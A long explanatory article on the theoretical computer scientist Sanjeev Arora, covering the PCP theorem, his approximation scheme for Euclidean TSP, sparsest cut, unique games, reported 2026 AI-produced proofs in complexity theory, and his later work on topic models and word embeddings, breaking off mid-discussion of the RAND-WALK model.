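# Sanjeev Arora: from complexity theory to Princeton Language and Intelligence

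## Education, early career and the PCP theorem

Sanjeev Arora is a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University. His best-known result is the PCP theorem, which he proved with several colleagues in 1992. It concerns how little of a proof a reader needs to see to trust it, and it turned out to explain why many practical problems are hard to solve even approximately. He has since moved to the theory of machine learning, and in September 2023 he became the founding director of Princeton Language and Intelligence, the university's research initiative on large AI models.

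Arora earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics with computer science at MIT in 1990 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994, according to the National Academy of Sciences, which elected him a member in 2018. Umesh Vazirani supervised his doctorate. Arora joined the Princeton faculty in 1994 and has taught there ever since. The two papers behind the PCP theorem had appeared back to back in the proceedings of a 1992 conference, while he was still a graduate student.

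### 3SAT and approximate answers

An algorithm counts as fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n. The class P holds the yes/no problems that fast algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a fast algorithm can check. The standard example is 3SAT. The input is a logical formula made of clauses with at most three variables each, such as

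(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3) and (x4)

and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause hold. Here it is enough to set x3 and x4 to true. Checking such an answer takes a moment, even for a huge formula. Finding one is another matter, since n variables allow 2^n assignments. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a fast algorithm for 3SAT would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which would mean P = NP. Problems with this property are NP-hard.

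Many NP-hard problems are optimization problems, for which the obvious fallback is to accept a nearly optimal answer. MAX-3SAT is the version of 3SAT in which the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* defines an algorithm for such a problem as having approximation ratio α if its answer is always worth at least 1/α of the optimum. A ratio of 8/7 is easy to achieve for MAX-3SAT when every clause has three different variables. If each variable is set by a coin toss, a clause fails only when all three of its variables get the wrong value, which happens with probability 1/8, so on average 7/8 of the clauses are satisfied.

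Around 1990, almost nobody had the means to determine whether a cleverer algorithm could improve on the known approximations for a problem. One example is the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The best fast algorithms gave very poor approximations, yet researchers could not rule out a fast algorithm that always came within one per cent of the optimum.

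The obstacle was that one error can invalidate an ordinary proof. Cook and Levin's method turns a computation into a formula whose satisfying assignments are transcripts of that computation. A transcript with one false step proves nothing, but it still satisfies nearly all the clauses. The method therefore shows that satisfying every clause is hard, but leaves open whether satisfying 99 per cent of them is easy.

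### Proofs that survive a spot check

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof written so that a checker who reads a few randomly chosen symbols catches any false claim with high probability. The formal definition limits two resources. The checker is a fast program that reads the claim in full, tosses some coins, uses them to choose places in the proof, reads the bits there and then accepts or rejects. A problem belongs to the class PCP(r, q) if it has a checker that tosses on the order of r coins, reads on the order of q bits, and meets two conditions:

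- if the true answer is yes, there is a proof that the checker accepts however the coins fall;
- if the true answer is no, the checker rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2.

The PCP theorem is the equation NP = PCP(log n, 1). Every problem in NP has proofs that a checker can verify by reading a constant number of bits, however long the claim is, and using a number of coin tosses proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Repeating the check k times with fresh coin tosses cuts the chance of error to 1 in 2^k.

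The logarithm matters as much as the constant because the link to approximation depends on it. If the checker tosses c log n coins, there are only n^c possible outcomes, so a computer can go through all of the checker's possible behaviour in polynomial time.

Arora acknowledges that the result has "a strong ring of implausibility". If a long proof has one bad line, a reader who samples only a few lines will almost certainly miss it. Repeating every line many times does not help, because whoever writes a false proof is free not to repeat the mistake. The theorem shows that a proof can be mechanically rewritten so that any error spreads across the whole text. This works only for proofs in a formal logical system. Few mathematicians used such systems in 1992, but they matter again in Arora's later work on AI that writes proofs.

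### The two papers of 1992

The ideas behind the PCP theorem came from research on interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover with unlimited computing power instead of reading a written proof. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, followed by Adi Shamir, showed that such questioning can verify far more than the problems in NP. They treated logical formulas as polynomials. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund then used similar algebra to show that a fast checker can verify even exponentially long proofs if it can jump to any place in them.

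Two groups scaled this down to proofs of ordinary length in 1991. One of them, Uriel Feige, Shafi Goldwasser, László Lovász, Shmuel Safra and Mario Szegedy, used about log n · log log n random coins and read about as many bits of the proof. They also found a connection to approximation that drew wide attention. A fast algorithm that approximated clique within any constant factor would solve every NP problem in only slightly more than polynomial time, so they called approximating clique "almost" NP-hard.

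*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998), the journal version of the 1992 paper, originally aimed to remove the "almost". Arora and Safra reduced the number of coins to order log n, which gave an exact description of NP and made approximating clique within any constant factor NP-hard outright. To their surprise, the same technique then reduced the number of bits read to roughly the square root of log n. Nothing seemed to prevent a further reduction, and their draft posed whether one was possible as an open problem. Szegedy and Madhu Sudan soon noticed independently that a checker that read a constant number of bits would settle the status of MAX-3SAT.

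Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy reached the constant within months, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*. Arora is the only author the two papers share. Researchers credit the theorem to both papers jointly because the second relied so heavily on the method of the first, which was still unpublished.

### How the proof works

It is enough to build a checker for 3SAT, since every other NP problem translates into it. A valid proof encodes a satisfying assignment.

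The assignment is encoded as a polynomial. As a toy example, the simplest polynomial with the values 1, 0, 1 at the points 0, 1 and 2 is (x − 1)², and the encoding consists of its values at all 101 points of the arithmetic modulo 101. Changing the last bit, so that the assignment is 1, 0, 0, changes the polynomial to (x − 1)(x − 2)/2. The two polynomials agree only at 0 and 1, so changing one bit of three changes 99 of the 101 entries. A local error spreads across the encoding in this way because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree in at most d places. A similar bound holds for several variables.

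For a long assignment, a polynomial in one variable would have degree close to n, and the checker would have to read about n values to determine it. The actual construction arranges the bits in a grid of many dimensions, which keeps the degree near a small power of log n and the table of values polynomial in length.

Next the checker must check that the table holds the values of a low-degree polynomial, because a cheat could fill it with anything. It picks a random line through the grid. Along a line, a low-degree polynomial in many variables becomes a low-degree polynomial in one variable, and the proof includes a second table that lists this one-variable polynomial for every line. The checker looks up the polynomial for its line and compares it with the main table at one random point on the line. According to Arora's survey, a table that fails this test one time in a hundred differs from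 some low-degree polynomial in at most two per cent of its entries.

The polynomial must also encode an assignment that satisfies the formula. The algebraic method from 1990 turns each clause into an expression that equals zero exactly when the clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause (x1 or not x2 or x3) becomes (1 − x1) · x2 · (1 − x3). To test whether all these expressions equal zero, the checker multiplies them by the values of a randomly chosen polynomial and checks whether the sum of the products is zero. If even one clause fails, the sum is nonzero with probability at least 7/8. A further protocol verifies the sum without adding up every term.

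The resulting checker looks at a constant number of table entries, but each entry is still some power of log n bits long, which is too much. The remedy is to compose checkers, a technique Arora and Safra invented. Once the outer checker has chosen which entries to read, its verdict depends on a simple test of those few strings. Whether the strings pass is itself a small claim, which a second, inner checker can verify by spot checks. For this to work, the proof must contain the strings in encoded form, along with a small extra proof for each possible outcome of the outer checker's coin tosses.

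Arora and colleagues apply this in three stages, reducing the length of an entry from a power of log n to a power of log log n and finally to a single bit. The number of coins the last inner checker tosses grows with the square of its input's length, but by that stage the input is so small that the total hardly changes. Each stage adds at most 1/16 to the chance of error, so the finished checker errs with probability at most 3/16.

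The constant number of bits a checker reads can be large. In *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006) report an estimate of about a million bits for the 1992 checker at an error of one half. Johan Håstad later reduced this to three bits with almost the same error, work that won him ACM SIGACT's 2011 Gödel Prize.

### From spot checks to MAX-3SAT

An example shows how the theorem relates to approximation. Suppose a formula made of three-variable clauses is either satisfiable or so far from satisfiable that every assignment violates at least 10 per cent of the clauses. To check an assignment offered as proof that the formula is satisfiable, a checker picks a clause at random, reads the values of its three variables and sees whether the clause holds. If the formula is unsatisfiable, each pick finds a violated clause with probability at least 0.1, so 44 picks read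 at most 132 symbols and miss the error with probability at most 0.9^44, about 1 per cent. These limits hold for a proof of any length. Only the number of random coin flips grows, from about 10 per pick for a thousand clauses to about 30 for a billion.

An ordinary unsatisfiable formula might have an assignment that breaks one clause in a billion, and then the 44 picks would almost certainly find nothing. What makes the spot check work is the gap between "all clauses hold" and "at least a tenth fail". The PCP theorem is equivalent to the claim that a fast procedure can turn any NP problem into formulas with a gap of some fixed size. Arora and colleagues build the gap as follows:

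1. Take any problem in NP and an input of length n. By the theorem there is a checker that tosses c log n coins and reads q bits.
2. Create one true/false variable for each place in the proof. An assignment to these variables is now the same thing as a purported proof.
3. For each of the n^c ways the coins can fall, write the condition "the checker accepts" as a small formula. It involves only q places in the proof, so at most q · 2^q clauses of three variables are enough, with the help of some extra variables.
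4. Join the small formulas into one. It has at most q · 2^q · n^c clauses, and since q and c are constants, a computer can write it out in polynomial time.

If the answer to the original question is yes, a correct proof satisfies every clause. If the answer is no, the checker rejects any assignment for at least half of the coin outcomes, and each rejection means at least one clause is unsatisfied. So every assignment leaves at least a fraction ε = 1/(q · 2^(q+1)) of the clauses unsatisfied.

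A fast algorithm for MAX-3SAT with an approximation ratio below 1/(1 − ε) would satisfy more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses in a "yes" formula, which no assignment can do for a "no" formula. Counting the satisfied clauses would therefore answer the original question. Because that question could come from any problem in NP, approximating MAX-3SAT this closely is NP-hard, and a fast algorithm for it would mean that P equals NP.

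With q at a million, this construction gives an ε with about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. That is enough for the theorem, because ε does not shrink as formulas grow, but it is useless for working out how well an algorithm can do, which is why so much later work went into improving the constant. Håstad's checker tests only whether the sum of three bits is even or odd, a condition that four clauses can express. If half of the tests fail, about one clause in eight is unsatisfied, the same share that a random assignment leaves unsatisfied on average. So 8/7 is the best ratio a fast algorithm can guarantee for MAX-3SAT unless P = NP.

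The theorem quickly had wide consequences because of earlier work by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. They had shown that, in a large family of problems, either every problem has an approximation scheme, meaning fast algorithms that get within any chosen percentage of the optimum, or none of the hardest ones does. MAX-3SAT is among the hardest, so the theorem ruled out schemes for all the hardest ones unless P = NP. These include splitting a network so as to cut the most links, finding the shortest string that contains a given set of strings, and the metric travelling salesman problem, in which a direct trip is never longer than a detour (Arora later found a scheme for the special case of points in the plane). Arora and his four coauthors proved a stronger result for clique, showing that even a ratio of N^ε, for some fixed ε above zero and a network of N points, is NP-hard to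 achieve.

Dinur (2007) recalls in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* that before the PCP theorem, nobody could explain why some problems allowed good approximations and others did not. Afterwards, researchers could look for the exact ratio at which a problem becomes hard to approximate. This search led Arora's student Subhash Khot to the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002.

### Prizes and a simpler proof

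Arora wrote up the theorem in his dissertation, *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs and Hardness of Approximation Problems* (1994), together with hardness results for problems about lattices and error-correcting codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave it a Doctoral Dissertation Award for 1995. The other winner that year was Daniel Spielman, whose thesis dealt partly with holographic proofs, which are closely related to PCPs.

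ACM SIGACT's 2001 Gödel Prize, for outstanding journal articles in theoretical computer science, went to Arora, Feige, Goldwasser, Lund, Lovász, Motwani, Safra, Sudan and Szegedy. It covered the two 1992 papers and the earlier clique paper. The citation recognizes the new description of NP and the discovery that some problems stay hard even when only an approximate solution is required.

Sudan, who co-wrote the original proof, and Radhakrishnan call the early constructions "a little too complex" and welcome Irit Dinur's alternative, first circulated in 2005, as dramatically simpler. Her proof widens the gap directly. It starts from the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If this is impossible, every colouring fails on at least one link, and the best colouring may fail on only one. Each round of her construction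 doubles the fraction of constraints that must fail, up to a fixed ceiling, while the network grows by at most a constant factor. Ten rounds turn one failure in a million into about one in a thousand. A number of rounds proportional to log n is enough to reach the ceiling, so the network stays polynomial in size.

To double the fraction, Dinur first adds harmless links until the network is well connected. She then labels each point with a colour for itself and for every point within a few steps, and replaces single links with longer walks. A walk of t steps fails if the labels at its two ends reveal any contradiction, so one bad link now spoils many walks, and the fraction of failures rises by a factor of about √t. Each label holds much more information than a single colour, so before the next round Dinur shrinks it back using composition, the technique that Arora and Safra introduced in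 1992.

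## Approximation algorithms, the complexity textbook and the results of 2026

The PCP theorem ruled out an approximation scheme for the metric travelling salesman problem unless P = NP. In 1996 Arora found a scheme for the case in which the cities are points on a flat map and distances are measured in straight lines.

### The travelling salesman in the plane

In *Approximation schemes for NP-hard geometric optimization problems*, Arora defines the traveling salesman problem as finding the shortest route that visits each of n points in the plane exactly once. In the usual version, the salesman also returns to the start. Twenty points allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips.

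The problem is NP-hard even in the plane. According to the citation for SIGACT's *2010 Gödel Prize*, nobody had yet shown it to be in NP. The length of a tour is a sum of square roots, and checking that it is less than a given number may require computing those roots to a great many digits.

Nicos Christofides gave the best earlier guarantee in 1976. His algorithm joins all the points by the shortest possible tree, which is shorter than the best tour. It then pairs up the points where an odd number of links meet, which adds at most half the length of the best tour. A single walk can then cover every link, and skipping points already visited does not lengthen it, so the resulting tour is at most 50 per cent longer than the best one. The argument works for any metric distances and does not use the geometry of the plane.

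Arora's theorem replaces the 50 per cent with any chosen percentage. For any fixed c above 1, the algorithm in *Nearly linear time approximation schemes for Euclidean TSP and other geometric problems* finds a tour at most 1 + 1/c times as long as the shortest, in time O(n (log n)^O(c)), where n is the number of points and the O notation hides constant factors. This running time is nearly proportional to n. With c = 10, the tour is at most 10 per cent too long. His initial version, in *Polynomial time approximation schemes for Euclidean TSP and other geometric problems*, took time n^O(c), still polynomial but much slower.

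### How the scheme works

With 1,000 points and c = 10, the algorithm encloses the points in the smallest possible square, divides it into a grid of 80,000 by 80,000 cells, and moves each point to the centre of its cell. No point moves more than 0.71 of a cell width, so the length of a tour changes by at most 1,420 cell widths. Any tour must cross the square and come back, a distance of at least 160,000 cell widths. Rounding therefore adds less than 1 per cent to the tour's length, and moving the points back to their true places can add about the same again.

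Next the algorithm places a larger square, 2^18 cells on a side, over the points. It shifts this square horizontally and vertically by random whole numbers of cells, within limits that keep all the points inside. It cuts the large square into four equal squares, cuts each of those into four, and continues for at most 18 rounds, until no square holds more than one rounded position.

The tour may cross a cut only at fixed places called portals, and each side of every square has 360 of them at equal intervals. After the first round, a square is 131,072 cells wide and its portals are about 364 cells apart. The spacing halves with every round. A tour that would otherwise cross between two portals has to bend to the nearest one and back, which adds at most the distance between neighboring portals.

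Without the random shift, these detours could make the tour too long. The points might lie close together along both sides of the first cut, so that the shortest tour crosses it hundreds of times, with a detour of up to 364 cell widths each time. With the shift, the probability that a given grid line becomes the first-round cut is at most 1 in 131,072. This probability at most doubles with each later round, while the spacing of the portals halves, so each round adds at most 1/360 of a cell width to the expected detour for each crossing, or 0.05 of a cell width over eighteen rounds. A tour crosses at most 1.41 grid lines for each cell width it travels, so the expected detours add at most about 7 per cent to its length. Detours and rounding together add less than 10 per cent.

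A single random shift may produce a tour that is too long. The algorithm can repeat the procedure with new random shifts and keep the shortest tour, or it can try every possible shift, which removes the randomness but multiplies the running time by roughly n².

The algorithm then finds the best tour that respects the portals by using dynamic programming, which solves small pieces once, stores the answers and builds larger answers from them. For each square, it goes through the possible lists of portals where the tour enters and leaves, including which entry leads to which exit. For each list, it stores the shortest set of paths that visits every point in the square. A square with one point is easy to solve. For a larger square, the algorithm combines the stored answers for its four quarters wherever the paths meet at the same portals. One stored answer per list is enough because the list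 contains everything about the rest of the tour that affects the paths inside the square.

The number of portals per side is proportional to c log n, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of portals, so the running time is n^O(c). To reduce it, Arora showed how to patch a tour that crosses one side of a square too often. The patch cuts the tour along that side and reconnects the ends with short segments beside it, which leaves at most two crossings and adds only a few times the length of the side. The random shift again keeps the expected added length small. The algorithm then needs to consider only O(c) crossings per side, which leaves (log n)^O(c) lists per square.

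There are still about 10^19 ways to choose ten portals out of 360 on one side of one square, so the scheme in this form is impractical for planning routes. Satish Rao and Warren Smith later reduced the running time to order n log n for fixed accuracy and dimension, and Bartal and Gottlieb removed the logarithm in *A linear time approximation scheme for Euclidean TSP*. Arora's method also works in any fixed number of dimensions and for related problems such as the Steiner tree problem, which involves finding the shortest network that connects the points when extra junctions are allowed.

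### Why general distances are harder

In one version of the travelling salesman problem, every distance is either 1 or 2. These distances are always metric, because any detour has length at least 2. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed how to translate MAX-3SAT into this problem in a way that preserves the gap from the PCP theorem. A satisfiable formula becomes a set of N cities with a tour of length N, using only steps of length 1. If every assignment leaves a fixed fraction of the clauses unsatisfied, every tour needs some fixed fraction δ of steps of length 2, so its length is at least (1 + δ)N. An approximation scheme with c larger than 1/δ could tell the two cases apart, which is NP-hard.

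Such examples cannot occur in the plane, where only a handful of points can all lie between 1 and 2 units from one another and a larger set has to spread out. Arora's algorithm exploits this by separating a region from the rest of the map with four short lines.

### Joseph Mitchell and the prizes

Joseph Mitchell independently found a scheme for the same problem at about the same time. He had been working on guillotine subdivisions, which are patterns that can be taken apart by repeated straight cuts from edge to edge. He showed that any tour can be lengthened slightly so that such cuts can divide it while meeting it in only a few places. Dynamic programming then finds the best tour of this kind. Mitchell described the scheme as a minor modification of his earlier result.

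The two men shared the 2010 Gödel Prize, Arora's second, for journal papers published in 1998 and 1999. SIGACT called the discovery "a crowning achievement of geometric optimization". ACM also gave Arora its 2011 award for mid-career researchers, now called the ACM Prize in Computing, although the Simons Foundation's *Sanjeev Arora, Ph.D* page lists it under 2012.

### Cutting a network in two

Arora's other prize-winning algorithm of this period splits a network into two large parts with few links between them. Finding the best split is NP-hard. In 1988 Tom Leighton and Rao achieved an approximation ratio of order log n for a network of n points. This remained the best ratio until 2004, when Arora, Rao and Umesh Vazirani improved it to order √(log n). For a million points, ignoring constants, the ratio drops from 20 to about 4.5. The paper won them the Fulkerson Prize, an award for discrete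 mathematics, in 2012.

Their algorithm starts from a semidefinite relaxation, an easier version of the problem that a computer can solve quickly. The relaxation lets each point of the network be a vector in a space of many dimensions, whereas an actual split puts each point in one of two places. It minimizes the total squared length of the links while requiring the vectors to spread out and their squared distances to satisfy the triangle inequality. Since every actual split is one of the allowed arrangements, the minimum is never more than the total for the best split.

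The algorithm then has to turn the vectors into an actual split. Arora, Rao and Vazirani proved that a well-spread arrangement always contains two large groups whose squared distance from each other is at least Δ, where Δ is of order 1/√(log n). The algorithm picks a random radius between 0 and Δ and puts every point within that radius of one group on the same side. A link of squared length s is cut with probability at most s/Δ, so the expected number of cut links is at most 1/Δ times the relaxation's minimum. The approximation ratio is therefore of order √(log n). The split stays balanced because the two large groups end up on opposite sides.

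### Unique games and the algorithm of 2010

Many approximation algorithms since the 1990s have used semidefinite relaxations. Michel Goemans and David Williamson used one for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network in two to cut the most links, and guaranteed about 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of cut links. If true, Khot's Unique Games Conjecture would explain why nobody could improve on such figures.

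In a unique game, each point of a network needs a label, say a number from 0 to 6, and each link has a rule, such as "the label on the right is the label on the left plus 3, modulo 7", so one label determines its neighbour's. If some labelling satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each of the seven values at one point and following the links. If the best labelling breaks 1 per cent of the rules, this method fails, because a chain of 100 links has about a 63 per cent chance of including one whose rule is broken.

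The conjecture, as given in MIT OpenCourseWare, is that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no labelling satisfies even a fraction ε. The number of labels may depend on ε.

Arora helped find the strongest evidence against the unique games conjecture. He and others first showed that unique games are easy on expanders, networks so well connected that every sizeable group of points has many links to the rest. *Unique games a three act play* (2010) lists several of these results. In 2010 Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer extended the idea to all networks. Their algorithm removes a small share of the links to break any network into pieces that behave almost like expanders. Each piece falls short of being an expander in only a limited number of independent directions. A good labelling must lie close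 to the space those directions span, so the algorithm searches that space exhaustively.

For a game in which some labelling satisfies all but a fraction ε of the rules, this takes time of about 2^(n^a), where the exponent a shrinks towards zero as ε does. With a million points and a = 1/2, the search takes about 2^1,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. That is still slow, but researchers in 2010 believed that 3SAT had no comparable algorithm, so unique games looked easier than a typical NP-hard problem.

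The algorithm restricted what a proof of the conjecture could look like, but did not refute it. Suppose a proof translates a 3SAT formula with n variables into a unique game with n^k points. The 2010 algorithm solves the game in time 2^(n^(ka)). If ka were less than 1, that would solve 3SAT much faster than researchers thought possible. So k had to be at least 1/a, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Aaronson makes the same point in *Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research*, saying that a proof was possible, but only one that enormously enlarges the input.

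### The Unique Games Conjecture proved

In January 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker form of the Unique Games Conjecture. It shows that it is NP-hard to tell games in which half of the rules can hold at once from games in which almost none can. Barak described this as significant progress towards the full conjecture in *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory.

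An unreleased OpenAI model proved the rest. Minzer heard rumours of the proof on 11 September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), and three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone before it appeared. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, among 722 papers on 377 problems. According to *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, the model proved that for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a polynomial-time procedure turns 3SAT formulas into unique games with a fixed set of labels. If the formula is satisfiable, some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's rules, and if it is unsatisfiable, no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ.

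The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that some Lean files in the release seemed to cover less than the papers they accompany. The Lean version for unique games covers the full statement in 475 files, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), and also proves a PCP theorem from scratch, along the lines of Dinur's proof.

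The new ingredient is a way of encoding labels. A checker compares two places in the encoding that differ by a small random change. A correct encoding should nearly always pass, but the one behind the 2018 result passed only about half the time. The model built a nonlinear map whose value the random change almost never alters, although any rich enough family of linear measurements detects the change at least one time in eight. The main structural theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra then applies without modification. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, called the encoding a "completely new bizarre code" in messages that her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes in *The Mathocalypse*. He wrote there, the day after the release, that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

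Separate papers in the same release prove some of the main consequences directly. They show that it is NP-hard to beat Goemans and Williamson's 87.8 per cent guarantee for Max-Cut, or to guarantee better than a factor of two for Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the fewest points that touch every link. The release also includes hardness results for a version of the graph partitioning problem that Arora, Rao and Vazirani approximated.

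The 2010 algorithm is still correct, and its running time is unchanged. NP-hardness is evidence only against polynomial-time algorithms, and 2^(n^a) is not polynomial. But the proof overturned the suspicion, raised by the algorithm, that unique games might be too easy to be NP-hard.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, made precise the belief that 3SAT allows nothing comparable to the 2010 algorithm. It states that for some fixed s above zero, every algorithm for 3SAT needs time 2^(sn) on formulas with n variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) lists the paper containing it as dated 17 October and revised on 25 October.

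The new algorithm solves 3SAT and counts the satisfying assignments in time 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. Because √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below sn for every fixed s > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which also refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, for which they used ChatGPT extensively.

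The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm does nothing more sophisticated than trying every assignment until the input reaches 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. The algorithm also doesn't help with the general travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3SAT adds too many variables. The best exact algorithms for that problem still take time of about 2^n.

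The refutation changes how the 2010 algorithm compares with algorithms for 3SAT, and it changes the argument about k. Unique games and 3SAT now both have subexponential algorithms, but the one for unique games is much faster. Its exponent is a small power of n, while the exponent for 3SAT is n divided by a factor that grows extremely slowly. The lower limit on k used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis and now needs another assumption, for example that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^b) with b below 1. This assumption is weaker than the old one, and the October algorithm is far too slow to contradict it. A translation with ka below 1 would therefore still be a major discovery about 3SAT. The 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not depend on the hypothesis.

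### The textbook

Arora and Barak also wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach* (2009). It is for beginning graduate students, has more than 300 exercises, and assumes almost no background beyond mathematical maturity. It starts with Turing machines and the basic classes of problems, goes on to lower bounds for restricted kinds of computation, and ends with advanced topics. In a draft, *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2007), these include average-case complexity, the PCP theorem, quantum computing and derandomization, the study of when algorithms can do without coin tosses. Arora and Barak also wanted to reach physicists, mathematicians and other scientists, so they made almost every chapter readable on its own, preferably after chapters 1, 2 and 7.

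The textbook's definitions and theorems still hold, but several questions in its subject that were open in 2009 have since been settled. A reader now has to treat the Unique Games Conjecture as a theorem and the Exponential Time Hypothesis as false. OpenAI's October release also included a proof that L = BPL. This means that if a computer can solve a yes/no problem using coin tosses, with a small chance of error and memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, it can also solve the problem without coin tosses in logarithmic memory.

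In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant needs only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The permanent has the same formula without the minus signs, but the proofs show that it needs more than any polynomial number. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

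On 28 November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI companies were withholding a solution to P versus NP. No solution was public at the time. If P equals NP, fast exact algorithms exist for the travelling salesman problem, Max-Cut and unique games.

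## The turn to machine learning: word vectors, private training data and skills

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so a fast algorithm may still do well on the inputs people have in practice. Machine learning is full of NP-hard problems, which drew Arora into the field.

*Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, April 2012), one of Arora's early papers in machine learning, deals with finding the themes in a large collection of documents. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. Working out the mixture is NP-hard in the worst case, even with two topics. The paper gives a fast algorithm for collections in which every topic has an "anchor" word that hardly ever appears without that topic. A later version matched the best standard methods and ran orders of magnitude faster.

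In his 2015 talk *Overcoming Intractability in Unsupervised Learning*, Arora observed that most natural problems in learning from unlabelled data are NP-hard, and that the success of several heuristics was "also a mystery". He suspected that theorists had made their models more general than necessary. In *Diving into the Mysteries of Deep Learning*, Hulette (2018) asked him whether he had shifted away from complexity theory. Arora replied that he had always enjoyed "venturing into new fields", but he played down the change, explaining that training a neural network is NP-hard in theory and he wanted to know why computers manage it at enormous scale.

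From 2017 to 2020 he divided his time between Princeton and the nearby Institute for Advanced Study, where he led a programme in theoretical machine learning. On 7 August 2018 he gave a plenary lecture on the subject at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Rio de Janeiro. In the accompanying article, *Mathematics of Machine Learning* (Arora, 2018), he told mathematicians that the field's practical success was outpacing their understanding of it.

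### Why word vectors solve analogies

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. By 2014, the programs word2vec and GloVe were producing embeddings in which vector arithmetic could complete analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, other than those three, is "queen".

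Embeddings start from counts of which words appear near each other. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, w′) = log [ p(w, w′) / (p(w) p(w′)) ]

Here p(w) is the probability of the word w, and p(w, w′) is the probability of finding w and w′ together. If each appears once in every 10,000 words and their positions are unrelated, the pair appears once in 100 million places. If the pair appears 100 times as often, its PMI is log 100, or about 4.6.

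A table of the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between every two words in a vocabulary of 68,430 has 4.7 billion entries. Yet researchers had found that a vector of 300 numbers for each word, about 20 million numbers in all, reproduces the table fairly well. The PMI of two words is roughly the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In *RAND-WALK* (2015), Arora, Yuanzhi Li, Yingyu Liang, Tengyu Ma and Andrej Risteski offered an explanation for this.

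Their model describes an imaginary process that writes text. A unit vector c, called the "discourse vector", represents what the text is currently about and drifts in small random steps. Each word w has a fixed vector v_w, and the probability that it comes next is exp(c · v_w) / Z_c, where Z_c is the sum of exp(c · v) over the whole vocabulary. Words whose vectors point the same way as c are much more likely, so words that appear close together tend to have similar vectors.

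The crucial assumption is that the word vectors, taken together, point about equally in all directions. Then Z_c has nearly the same value Z whatever the text is about. Since c barely moves from one word to the next, the probability of a pair is the average of exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)) / Z² over all directions of c. In d dimensions, the inner product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector u follows roughly a bell curve with variance |u|²/d, and the exponential of such a quantity averages exp(|u|²/2d). So

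log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

and subtracting the second formula, once for each word, from the first leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d.

Word meanings have a lot of fine structure, so it is surprising that the vectors look evenly scattered. Arora and his coauthors checked this on three billion words of Wikipedia. For 1,000 random directions, Z_c mostly stayed within 10 per cent of its average. The formula for pairs had an average error of about 5 per cent, but the formula for PMI was off by 17 per cent.

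That error ought to ruin the analogies, because the calculation that picks "queen" involves six inner products and the best answer typically beats the runner-up by only 10 to 15 per cent.

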